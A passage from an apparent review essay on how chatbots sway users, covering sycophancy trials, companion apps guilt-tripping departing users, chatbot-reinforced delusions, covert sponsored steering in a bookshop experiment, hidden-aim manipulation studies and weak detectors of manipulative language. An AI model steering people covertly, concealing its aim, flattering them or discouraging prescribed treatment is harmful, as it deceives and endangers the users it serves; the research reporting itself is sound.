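Later experiments make the effect on beliefs look smaller. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 1,364 participants, including a group without a chatbot. The others discussed personal problems with a chatbot 12 times over three weeks. The topics included ending a friendship and neglecting sleep, where agreement might do harm. The researchers used a second step to remove any affirming language from the neutral chatbot's replies.

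Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than users of one that challenged them, but no more certain than users of the neutral one. They also did not rate themselves more favourably against the average person, an effect that Rathje and colleagues had found. In a separate study of 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more than a neutral one did. These results suggest that much of the difference in Cheng's experiments came from the critical chatbot. Alternatively, users may have taken the neutral replies as agreement too.

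The sycophantic chatbot affected users' relationships more clearly. Users felt more understood by it, and this feeling grew over the three weeks even though the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations. By the end, they were almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, but were slightly less satisfied with that contact, rating it 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale. In another of the experiments, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who preferred another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

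Conlon and Schwardmann provide the strongest evidence against the loop. They gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or decided without one. The default chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, people who initially leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 SD closer together than those who had no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had expected the gap to widen.

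This is probably because even a biased adviser provides some information. The default chatbot still mentioned counterarguments and facts that people had not considered, and it made them slightly more accurate on questions with correct answers. People may also discount flattery once they are used to it, since those who used AI at least weekly moved closer together than others did. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, the gap narrowed less but was still no wider than without a chatbot.

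This is good evidence that default chatbots do not generally push people towards extremes. It applies less to the man and his sister. A chatbot can give someone new facts about investing, but Nora's only information about the sister comes from him. He also has more reason to want to be right about her than about a hypothetical investment.

### When the user says goodbye

Companion apps can also appeal to a user's affection. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how these apps respond when a user tries to leave. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. In each conversation, it exchanged four messages with the app and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers then judged whether the app's reply used emotional pressure, such as by making the user feel guilty or hinting that they would miss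 something.

On five of the apps, 37.4% of replies did so. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced no such replies. The audit does not show why the others did. Most of the apps earn money by keeping people engaged, but some also host characters that users have written, and a clingy reply from one of these may be in character.

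To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. Another 1,137 people only read a goodbye and the reply to it, then rated how much they would want to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Wish to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
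|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The hint that Jessie had something else to say kept people longest, and it worked equally well after five minutes as after 15. They stayed out of curiosity and did not report more enjoyment. Some of the extra time is unsurprising, since people who are told there is one more thing will probably ask what it is. More forceful replies made people angry, and some stayed just long enough to object. Of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about 43% included a polite response, even though three-quarters of the users also repeated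 that they were leaving.

Readers rated all these replies as more manipulative than the neutral one, but the hint did not make them any more inclined to stop using the app or warn others about it. The readers were imagining the situation, and nobody measured whether the people who stayed with Jessie had recognised the tactic at the time.

### Delusions that develop in long conversations

The most serious version of the loop ends in a delusion, a fixed belief that a person keeps despite evidence against it. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. He took a large dose of psilocybin mushrooms with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, then slept a total of about five hours over six nights. During this time he talked at length with ChatGPT and came to believe that his brain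 had been perfected.

The transcript shows the chatbot encouraging him. When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, it suggested he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness". It also gave some sensible advice, such as not to leave his job without a plan. But it discouraged him from taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic doctors had prescribed, and he cited a chatbot's advice when he refused it. Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of the episode. The case is stronger evidence that a chatbot can interfere with treatment than that it can cause psychosis.

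Other cases have similar complications. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports on a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot had suggested over thousands of messages that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and fluctuating confusion, which can have a physical cause. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who began spending most evenings with a chatbot after doctors had diagnosed psychosis. The chatbot cannot have started the illness, but it may have made the illness harder to treat.

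*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) examines 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The researchers used a language model to label the messages and compared a sample with their own labels. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21% presented the chatbot as sentient. Conversations tended to continue much longer after a message that expressed romantic interest or friendship. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

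These logs are evidence that the loop can occur, with a user and a chatbot developing a false belief together over thousands of messages. They don't establish how common it is or whether sycophancy caused it. Many of the participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and the researchers left out logs that showed no delusions and had no comparison group. Since chatbots also agree with healthy users most of the time, the 80% figure may not be unusual. Long conversations could encourage declarations of love, or people who have fallen in love with a chatbot may talk to it for longer.

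Hospital records avoid some of this selection. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* uses records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center between December 2022 and April 2026 to identify 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. Raters judged that 28 of them had AI psychosis, usually because a chatbot had reinforced distorted ideas they already had. Seventeen of those 28 were having their first psychotic episode, so chatbots may matter most while an illness is developing. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no record of having talked to a chatbot. Delusions have long drawn on the technology of their time, and Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 account of patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them.

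*Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a chatbot's sycophancy and false information act together with a user's existing vulnerability. The proposal fits the cases, but to test it, researchers would need to follow similar people with and without heavy chatbot use.

There is no good estimate of how often chatbots cause delusions. The best available figure for how many people talk to a chatbot while psychotic or manic comes from OpenAI. Shah and Morrin report that the company's automated analysis suggests 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, or about 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania. That figure includes people who would have been ill anyway.

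Danish researchers screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. Moore and colleagues report that a chatbot may have been harmful to 38 of them. That is also about 0.07%, but the match is a coincidence, since one figure counts users with symptoms and the other counts patients with possible harm. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who leads the Danish group, told Futurism that there are probably far more cases, because the records include only what staff wrote down. But a note that a chatbot may have been harmful does not establish that it was.

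### Reduced loneliness and the charge of deception

Companion chatbots also help people. De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier finding that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness, largely because users felt heard. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a therapy chatbot than those on a waiting list, though this is an easy comparison to beat because the waiting group received nothing. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, users felt better after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after talking to the others, but their emotional wellbeing over the whole trial was no different.

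These benefits suggest that not everyone who is fond of a companion app has been deceived. The man knows that Nora is software. If he feels less lonely after talking about his day, the relief is real, and he doesn't have to believe anything false to feel it. Readers can likewise find comfort in a novel without thinking that its characters exist.

But some of the comfort may depend on the user not thinking about what Nora is. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, which found that AI can help people feel heard, but less so when the response is labeled as AI. A user who feels better because he believes Nora "really cares" does benefit, but his belief is probably false. Whether the company deceived him depends on what it led him to believe, not on whether he feels better.

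The benefits do even less to justify the pressure that some apps put on people who try to leave. An app can help users feel heard without making them feel guilty for leaving, and Flourish did not use guilt when its users left.

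## How a chatbot with a hidden aim steers a choice, and how few people notice

A companion app that pleads with its user to stay makes its aim fairly obvious. A chatbot can also serve a hidden aim while giving what looks like ordinary advice. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for a sea thriller to read on a long flight, and a publisher has paid the chatbot's owner to promote one title. The payment could affect the answer in several ways:

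- The chatbot puts the promoted thriller at the top of its list and leaves out a better one.
- It describes the promoted book's storms and mutinies at length, but says of a rival only that it starts slowly.
- It connects the promoted book to something she mentioned, such as learning to sail as a child.
- It supplies so many facts about the book, the author and the reviews that she has no time to check them.

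Every sentence in such an answer could be true, and none of them would tell her about the payment.

### Five versions of a bookshop

The experiment by Salvi and colleagues comes close to this situation. In January and February 2026 they had 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored at random, so these were on average no better or worse than the others. Each participant used one of five versions of the shop:

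1. a search page that listed sponsored books first;
2. a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally;
3. a chatbot with instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books;
4. the same persuading chatbot, with a warning beforehand and a "Sponsored" label on each promoted book;
5. a persuading chatbot with further instructions to hide what it was doing.

The chatbots ran on five models from different companies, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and the results did not differ reliably between them.

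| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Persuading chatbot, warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Persuading chatbot, concealing its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

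Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The neutral chatbot did not reliably lead people to choose sponsored books more often than the search page did, so conversation alone made little difference, and most of the effect came from the instruction to persuade.

The warning and labels lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues had planned the experiment to detect differences of about 10 points, so it may have missed a modest benefit from the labels. Still, more than half of the people who knew which books were sponsored chose one.

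The effect would probably be smaller for some other purchases. The researchers asked participants not to look the books up online, but someone buying a laptop would probably read a few reviews first.

### What the chatbots wrote about the other books

Salvi and colleagues identified eleven strategies in the conversations, six for making a book attractive and five for making it unattractive. They then had three AI models label every description, and counted a strategy only when all three agreed it was present.

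The persuading chatbots almost always praised sponsored books more warmly than the catalogue descriptions justified, and seldom did this for other books. They were 65 percentage points more likely to link a sponsored book to the reader's stated tastes. Outright false praise was rare, and only about 3 points more common for sponsored books. The chatbots attached caveats or warnings to unsponsored books 55 points more often, and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

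How the chatbot treated the unsponsored books best predicted what people chose. When every unsponsored book came with a caveat and no sponsored book did, people were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book than in conversations without that difference. The increase was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for personal links. The warm praise did not predict choices, but nearly every conversation contained it, so there was little variation to compare.

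These are correlations, because the models decided what to write as each conversation developed. A reader's existing interest in the sponsored book might have prompted cooler descriptions of the others. Still, the correlations suggest why a careful reader could miss the steering. People wary of advertising watch for exaggerated praise, and a dull sentence about a rival book does not look like advertising.

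When told to conceal their aim, the chatbots largely stopped giving dull descriptions and made personal links about half as often. The measured differences in strategy and language together accounted for over 90% of the gap between chatbots that concealed their aim and openly enthusiastic ones. The label hardly changed what the chatbots wrote, except that some presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

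### What the detection score measures

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or steering. Those who said yes named the books they thought the system had favoured. Each person's score was the share of those books that were sponsored, so someone who named two and was right about one scored 50%. Anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero.

With the persuading chatbot, 22.3% of participants reported bias, and the books they named were sponsored 80.1% of the time. Multiplying these figures gives the overall score of 17.9%, which is an average, not the share of participants who saw through the chatbot. If seeing through it means noticing bias and correctly naming at least one sponsored book, that share was between 17.9% and 22.3%.

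Most people who used the chatbot noticed nothing, but those who did were usually right about where the steering was. The published figures imply that about 12% of the search page's users reported bias, but only 24.4% of the books they named were sponsored, which is close to what guessing would produce.

Only 14.6% of users thought the concealing chatbot was biased, barely more than the 12% who thought so of the search page. Yet its users still made sponsored choices at twice the rate expected by chance. Concealment did reduce the chatbot's advantage over chance, from 41 percentage points to 21.

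The score probably understates what people knew. It was only 35.1% even among those who had been warned and had seen labels on the promoted books. Some of them may have ignored the labels, but others may have known which books were sponsored and not thought that this made the chatbot biased. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the label without connecting it to the chatbot's arguments. If the word "bias" kept some of these participants from reporting sponsorship they had noticed, it may have done the same in the other groups.

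### Did people want the books they chose?

Participants could keep their book or exchange it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable difference between the five versions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the persuading chatbots had convinced participants, since people who had only given in to pressure would have taken the money more often.

But most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average, and in a pilot nearly everyone preferred $2. Many participants evidently did not care much about the books. The groups would also have kept their books at equal rates if people were almost indifferent between the titles and a little encouragement could decide their choice. Either way, the steering did them little harm, because the sponsored books were selected at random. A real advertiser might pay to promote books that readers would otherwise reject.

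The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 points in the three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. It also fell by 3.2 points among users of the neutral chatbot, which had hardly influenced anyone. Some people seem to have objected to the hidden arrangement whether or not it had affected them. The drop was just as large in the group that had seen labels all along, which suggests that they learned something from the researchers' explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

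### Advertisements inside ordinary answers

The book shoppers were choosing a product, which might have reminded them that someone could be trying to sell them something. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, put advertisements in a chatbot's answers to people who were not shopping. They told 179 people that the study was about the chatbot's personality and had them use the chatbot for tasks such as writing a story, planning meals and drafting a cover letter. Some got ordinary answers, some got answers with product mentions, and some got answers with product mentions and a small "Sponsored" link underneath.

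The advertising system resembled existing online advertising. A language model assigned each request to a topic, guessed the user's interests and personality from the conversation, and worked a product from a list of ten "bidders" into the answer. Someone planning a trip might find one company's tours in the itinerary. The product stayed the same until the conversation moved to another topic.

Between two-thirds and seven-eighths of the people who received advertisements noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant thought the chatbot was "just giving suggestions", and 27 people asked it follow-up questions about the products. When the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models tested, people rated the answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than the answers without any. Perhaps a specific brand name makes advice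 sound better informed to a person who wants a concrete suggestion. In a separate test with a smaller model, however, an AI judge scored the answers with advertisements lower in every category.

About half of the people shown the "Sponsored" link said they had not noticed it, and only a handful clicked it. Several asked the chatbot to explain or remove the advertisements. Users found the labelled chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive, and many participants called the practice manipulative once they knew about it.

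Each group contained only about 30 people, so the differences in ratings are uncertain. The chatbot also inserted an advertisement whenever one was remotely relevant, almost eight times per conversation on average. A commercial service that advertised less often would probably be less annoying and harder to detect. But in the book experiment, participants mostly chose sponsored books despite a warning and prominent labels, so overlooked labels cannot explain that result.

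### Steering people towards a worse choice

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could lead people to options that were clearly bad for them. Their 233 participants each considered three imaginary situations, about either money or emotions.

In one of the money situations, people looked for a fitness tracker. One option met their stated needs and budget. The others were a suspiciously cheap product with hardly any reviews, one that had more features than needed and exceeded the budget, and one with a low price but a costly subscription. In one of the emotional situations, a person had fallen out with a close friend and could deal with the problem constructively, withdraw, vent, or take all the blame.

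People rated the four options, talked to a chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. Every chatbot used GPT-4o and had the participant's personality scores. The neutral version had instructions to help. The second had a hidden aim, set as a reward of 100 points if the person came to prefer one particular bad option, 50 for any other bad option and nothing for the best one. The third had the same aim plus a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt, charm and urgency.

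| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Money: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Money: mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Emotions: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotions: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
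| Emotions: mentioned signs of an ulterior motive | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different money figures, but the ones in this table match the effect sizes that Sabour and colleagues report.)

The list of tactics did not make the chatbot more effective at changing decisions. It may have made the chatbot easier to notice, since more than twice as many people in the money group volunteered a suspicion. But the groups were small, and the two percentages represent only about 5 and 11 people.

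The figures for suspicion come from open comments, because Sabour and colleagues did not ask participants whether the chatbot had an ulterior motive. More people may have had doubts than wrote them down. But most people called the chatbot helpful even when it had been working against them. In the money group, 86.8% called the chatbot with a hidden aim helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one.

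Sabour and colleagues also conclude that people are easier to manipulate about money than about emotions, though their figures do not clearly support this. Even with the neutral chatbot, people switched to harmful options more often in the money situations, perhaps because the bad products were tempting. The hidden aim raised that rate by 33 points for money and about 30 for emotions.

A more serious limitation is that nobody in the study stood to lose anything. Someone rating imaginary fitness trackers may accept advice that they would check before spending their own money. The emotional situations may be closer to ordinary use. Like the participants, the man who is angry with his sister would describe a quarrel to Nora in a few sentences, and he would not see the advice to keep his distance for a while as an advertisement.

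### Manipulative language is a poor guide to influence

Two large studies suggest that a company or regulator scanning conversations for recognisable tactics, such as guilt, threats and false urgency, would miss much of the influence of a chatbot with a hidden aim.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. In the study's dataset, PUPPET, some chatbots had a hidden harmful aim, some a hidden beneficial one and some none. Some also received the user's profile. A person who wrote about feeling lonely might get a chatbot that encouraged them to depend on it, or one that encouraged them to depend on it less. Other aims were to promote overwork, loosen people's attitudes to privacy, sell paid products or push one point of view.

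People rated a related statement, such as "AI can provide emotional or mental health support", from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Shen and colleagues then applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasive language. None of the measures of deceptive or manipulative language predicted how far people's beliefs moved. A simple rating of how persuasive the conversation seemed predicted this only weakly, with a correlation of .14.

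Four language models did better when asked directly to predict each person's final rating, with correlations of about .4 between predicted and actual change. This may be partly because the models were given each person's starting rating, and someone who starts at 95 has far more room to move down than up. Beliefs rose by only 3.3 points on average, but individual changes varied widely in both directions. That average combines harmful, beneficial and absent aims, so it does not measure how much a harmful aim added.

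*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, directly compared different instructions to a chatbot. Its 10,101 participants, in Britain, the United States and India, considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of winning them over to one side. The model was instructed to use manipulative tactics with one group, but not to deceive anyone or make things up with the other.

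The researchers used a language model, checked against human judgements, to count eight kinds of manipulative cue in the policy conversations. When instructed to manipulate, the chatbot used at least one cue in 30.3% of its replies, most often an appeal to fear, an appeal to guilt or an attack on some other group. When it had a covert goal but no instructions to manipulate, it still did so in 8.8% of replies.

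Yet using cues more than three times as often did not make Gemini more effective on policy. Both versions changed people's opinions, and their willingness to sign a petition, more than the cards did, with no reliable difference between the two. The pattern varied in the other subjects:

- For investments, both versions of the chatbot beat the cards. The one with instructions to manipulate was better at strengthening preferences that people already had, but no better at reversing them.
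- For supplements, only the version with instructions to manipulate reversed people's preferences more often than the cards. The other version strengthened existing preferences less often than the cards did.

Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries on most measures, so findings from one country may not hold in another.

People tended to change their beliefs and behaviour less when the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and to change their beliefs more when it attacked other groups or tried to make them doubt their surroundings. Fear and guilt may backfire, as the more forceful goodbyes from companion apps did when they made people angry, or the chatbot may have used them when someone was already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues did not vary the tactics one at a time or correct for the number of correlations they tested. The published figures also replace earlier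 ones affected by a data error.

The study has little bearing on how a manipulative chatbot compares with an honest one, because the cards were one-sided too. Its results are consistent with Sabour and colleagues' finding that a chatbot with a covert goal can be about as effective without instructions to use psychological tactics. A lack of pressure is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot's advice is good.

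### Why many factual claims persuade

Large experiments on political opinions suggest that supplying information is the most effective way to persuade people. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in Britain each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. The models argued for a set position using a randomly assigned strategy, and people rated their agreement from 0 to 100.

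Chatbots told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a control group, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Some well-known techniques were less effective than the simple instruction to persuade, including deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening, and moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's values.

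Strategies that produced more checkable claims tended to persuade better, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. At that rate, fifteen more claims would move the average listener by 4.5 points. The estimate comes from comparing whole strategies rather than varying only the number of claims, so something else about the fact-heavy conversations may have helped.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the same instruction to use facts made some models less accurate. Overall, 81% of claims were rated as more accurate than not. For the most recent version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when the model was told to use facts and 78% when it was given other instructions. GPT-4.5 showed a similar drop. A model that has to keep producing evidence may run short of good evidence and start using weaker evidence.

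False claims do not seem to make these conversations more persuasive. Once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, the number of inaccurate ones did not predict how far opinions moved. They also instructed one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive, but this test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Listeners still heard many false claims. In the conditions designed to persuade most, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, and almost 30% of them were inaccurate.

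Tailoring arguments to the listener added only about 0.4 points on average, though in the bookshop personal links were among the best predictors of choice. These results may both hold, since knowing someone's age and party may not help much in arguing about a tax, but a shopper's love of sailing is a relevant reason to recommend a sea thriller. The bookshop chatbots also used less analytical language for sponsored books than for the others. Facts may matter more for questions about what is true or what the government should do than for questions about what someone would enjoy.

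### Against expert human persuaders

If supplying many claims persuades people, a program has an advantage over a person because it can write faster. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, using conversations about British policies and a charity. They recruited 6,923 people to be persuaded and did not tell them whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

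The AI moved political opinions by about 13 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. Ordinary online workers moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 6.9, and the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants by 7.2. Competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3, although they had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours on research.

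Most of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more claims and reached 9.7 points, though the improvement could have been due to chance. None of the 275 people in the first two studies reliably outperformed the AI.

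The AI's replies normally averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers then restricted the AI to similar lengths and delays, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its claims per conversation fell from about 37, or one every 23 seconds in a typical 14-minute conversation, to about 12. People also said they learned less from it and found its arguments weaker.

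Slowing the AI changed the length, speed and content of its messages together, so this does not prove that the number of claims was responsible. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, including among the human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may persuade a little, that a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that a particular listener finds convincing, or that people may take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The pace may also give listeners less chance to think of objections.

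Listeners were not good at judging whether the claims were true. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to how strongly listeners felt that their partner had lied or made things up (correlation .05). Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. We would expect these results if people check a statement against the few relevant things they already know. Someone who knows little about housing policy has nothing to compare each new statistic with, and cannot stop to look it up without falling behind.

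The AI was also better at raising money. People could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to the AI or a canvasser from a firm that had worked for the charity for seven years. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person compared with a neutral chat, and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

These conversations were typed and between strangers, which gave the AI an advantage. The canvassers and debaters were used to speaking, and the software did not let them paste prepared text or start typing before their partner replied. A canvasser on a doorstep, or a friend whose judgement the listener trusts, might do much better.

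Most of the effect had also faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A conversation with the AI also had no detectable effect on a new decision about a £1 donation about four and a half months later. People had usually discussed a given issue only once, so these results don't show whether talking to a chatbot every day could renew the effect. A later eight-week experiment tested this.

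## Why people do not notice that their own minds have changed

Most people whom the bookshop chatbot steered did not notice, and noticing would not have told them whether the steering had worked. To know that, a shopper would have to remember what she wanted before the conversation, realise that she now wants something else, and correctly identify what changed her mind. People make mistakes at each of these steps, usually without knowing it, so they may confidently give a wrong answer when a researcher asks whether something influenced them.

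### People name plausible causes

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a supposed consumer survey in which 52 passers-by said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair, perhaps because shoppers like to see everything before they decide. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

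In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later answered eight prompts, such as to name a detergent. On average, memorising the related pair raised the share who gave the expected answer (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Students remembered the pairs but gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mothers used Tide. When the researchers suggested that the pairs might have had an effect, about a third agreed, but these reports matched the real influence poorly. For some words nobody reported an effect, and for others the number who reported one was more than twice the number whom the pairs had probably influenced.

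People also report influences that did not occur. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the scene's impact on readers. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact, and students who had not read it predicted that it would.

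Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain what influenced them much as an onlooker would, by judging whether something is the sort of thing that would have that effect, rather than by remembering their own thinking. This gives the right answer when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, but it can miss a subtle one. A woman who has just chosen a thriller with a chatbot's help will probably mention the book's storms and mutinies, even if she was swayed by the chatbot's flat description of a rival book.

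The experiments have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson point out. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. If a prompt raises the share of people who say "Tide" from 10% to 20%, about half of those people would have said it anyway, and "my mother uses Tide" may be the correct explanation for their answer.

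More recent evidence suggests that people have more insight into their choices. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed in nine features. Afterwards people said how much each feature had mattered, and the researchers compared these answers with the weights that best explained their choices. The correlations averaged .80 and .86 in two studies of homes and .57 in a study of films. They remained fairly high when the researchers excluded people who had considered only one feature.

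Observers who saw all of someone's choices described that person's decision process less accurately than the person did, which suggests people know something about their choices that an onlooker can't work out. Morris and colleagues add that some researchers in the 1970s and 1980s assumed everyone weighs every feature of their options, although many people use shortcuts. That assumption probably made it harder to measure people's self-knowledge.

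These participants could see every feature they were weighing, so Nisbett and Wilson would also expect them to answer accurately. But knowing how features affected a choice is different from knowing where a preference came from. The woman may know that she chose the thriller because it involves sailing, without knowing that the chatbot brought up sailing because a publisher had paid its owner.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly objects that sceptics about introspection have confused a decision process with its causes. Someone comparing stockings might describe the comparison correctly without knowing that the stockings' position had affected it. This may answer some of the criticism of introspection, but it does little to help someone who wants to know whether they have been steered, because steering is one of the causes of the decision process.

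### People misremember what they used to think

People who do not know what changed their minds could still notice the change if they remembered their old opinions. In a 1970 experiment by Bem and McConnell, which Nisbett and Wilson summarise, people wrote essays against their own views. Those who believed they had freely chosen to write them moved towards the position they had argued for. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion, while a control group remembered accurately.

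Goethals and Reckman found the same in 1973 with an issue that mattered more to people. They asked high-school students about busing, the policy of transporting children between schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, they put students who agreed with one another into groups of three and added a student who secretly worked for the researchers and argued the opposite. Most of the supporters of busing came to oppose it. The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original answers and warned that they would check the recalled answers for accuracy. On average, the former supporters remembered having opposed busing. None of the students said that the discussion had changed their position.

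Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, tested beliefs about facts instead of policies. At the start of a semester, they asked psychology students whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, and selected those with firm views. Six to eleven weeks later, 245 of these students read a text presenting research on one side of the question, gave their current belief, and tried to circle the number they had originally chosen. In the table, 1 is a firm belief in the student's original view and 9 is a firm belief in the opposite one.

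| | Before reading | After reading | Remembered as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, opposing text | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Experiment 1, supporting text | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Experiment 2, opposing text | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Experiment 2, supporting text | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

Students who read an opposing text changed their views by almost 1.8 points but remembered a change of only about 0.4. Ordinary forgetting cannot fully explain this, since students who read a supporting text had waited just as long and made much smaller errors. Remembering the text well did not make students more accurate about how much their views had changed.

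Wolfe and Williams draw on Ross's 1989 theory that people reconstruct an old opinion by starting from their present one and asking whether they are likely to have changed. Someone who assumes their views on discipline are stable will conclude that they always thought what they think now. Readers who pick up a false fact from a story and believe they already knew it make a similar mistake.

"Did you change your mind?" is a poor question because people answer it by comparing their present opinion with their memory of their earlier one, and that memory has often shifted in the same direction as the opinion.

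### People defend choices they did not make

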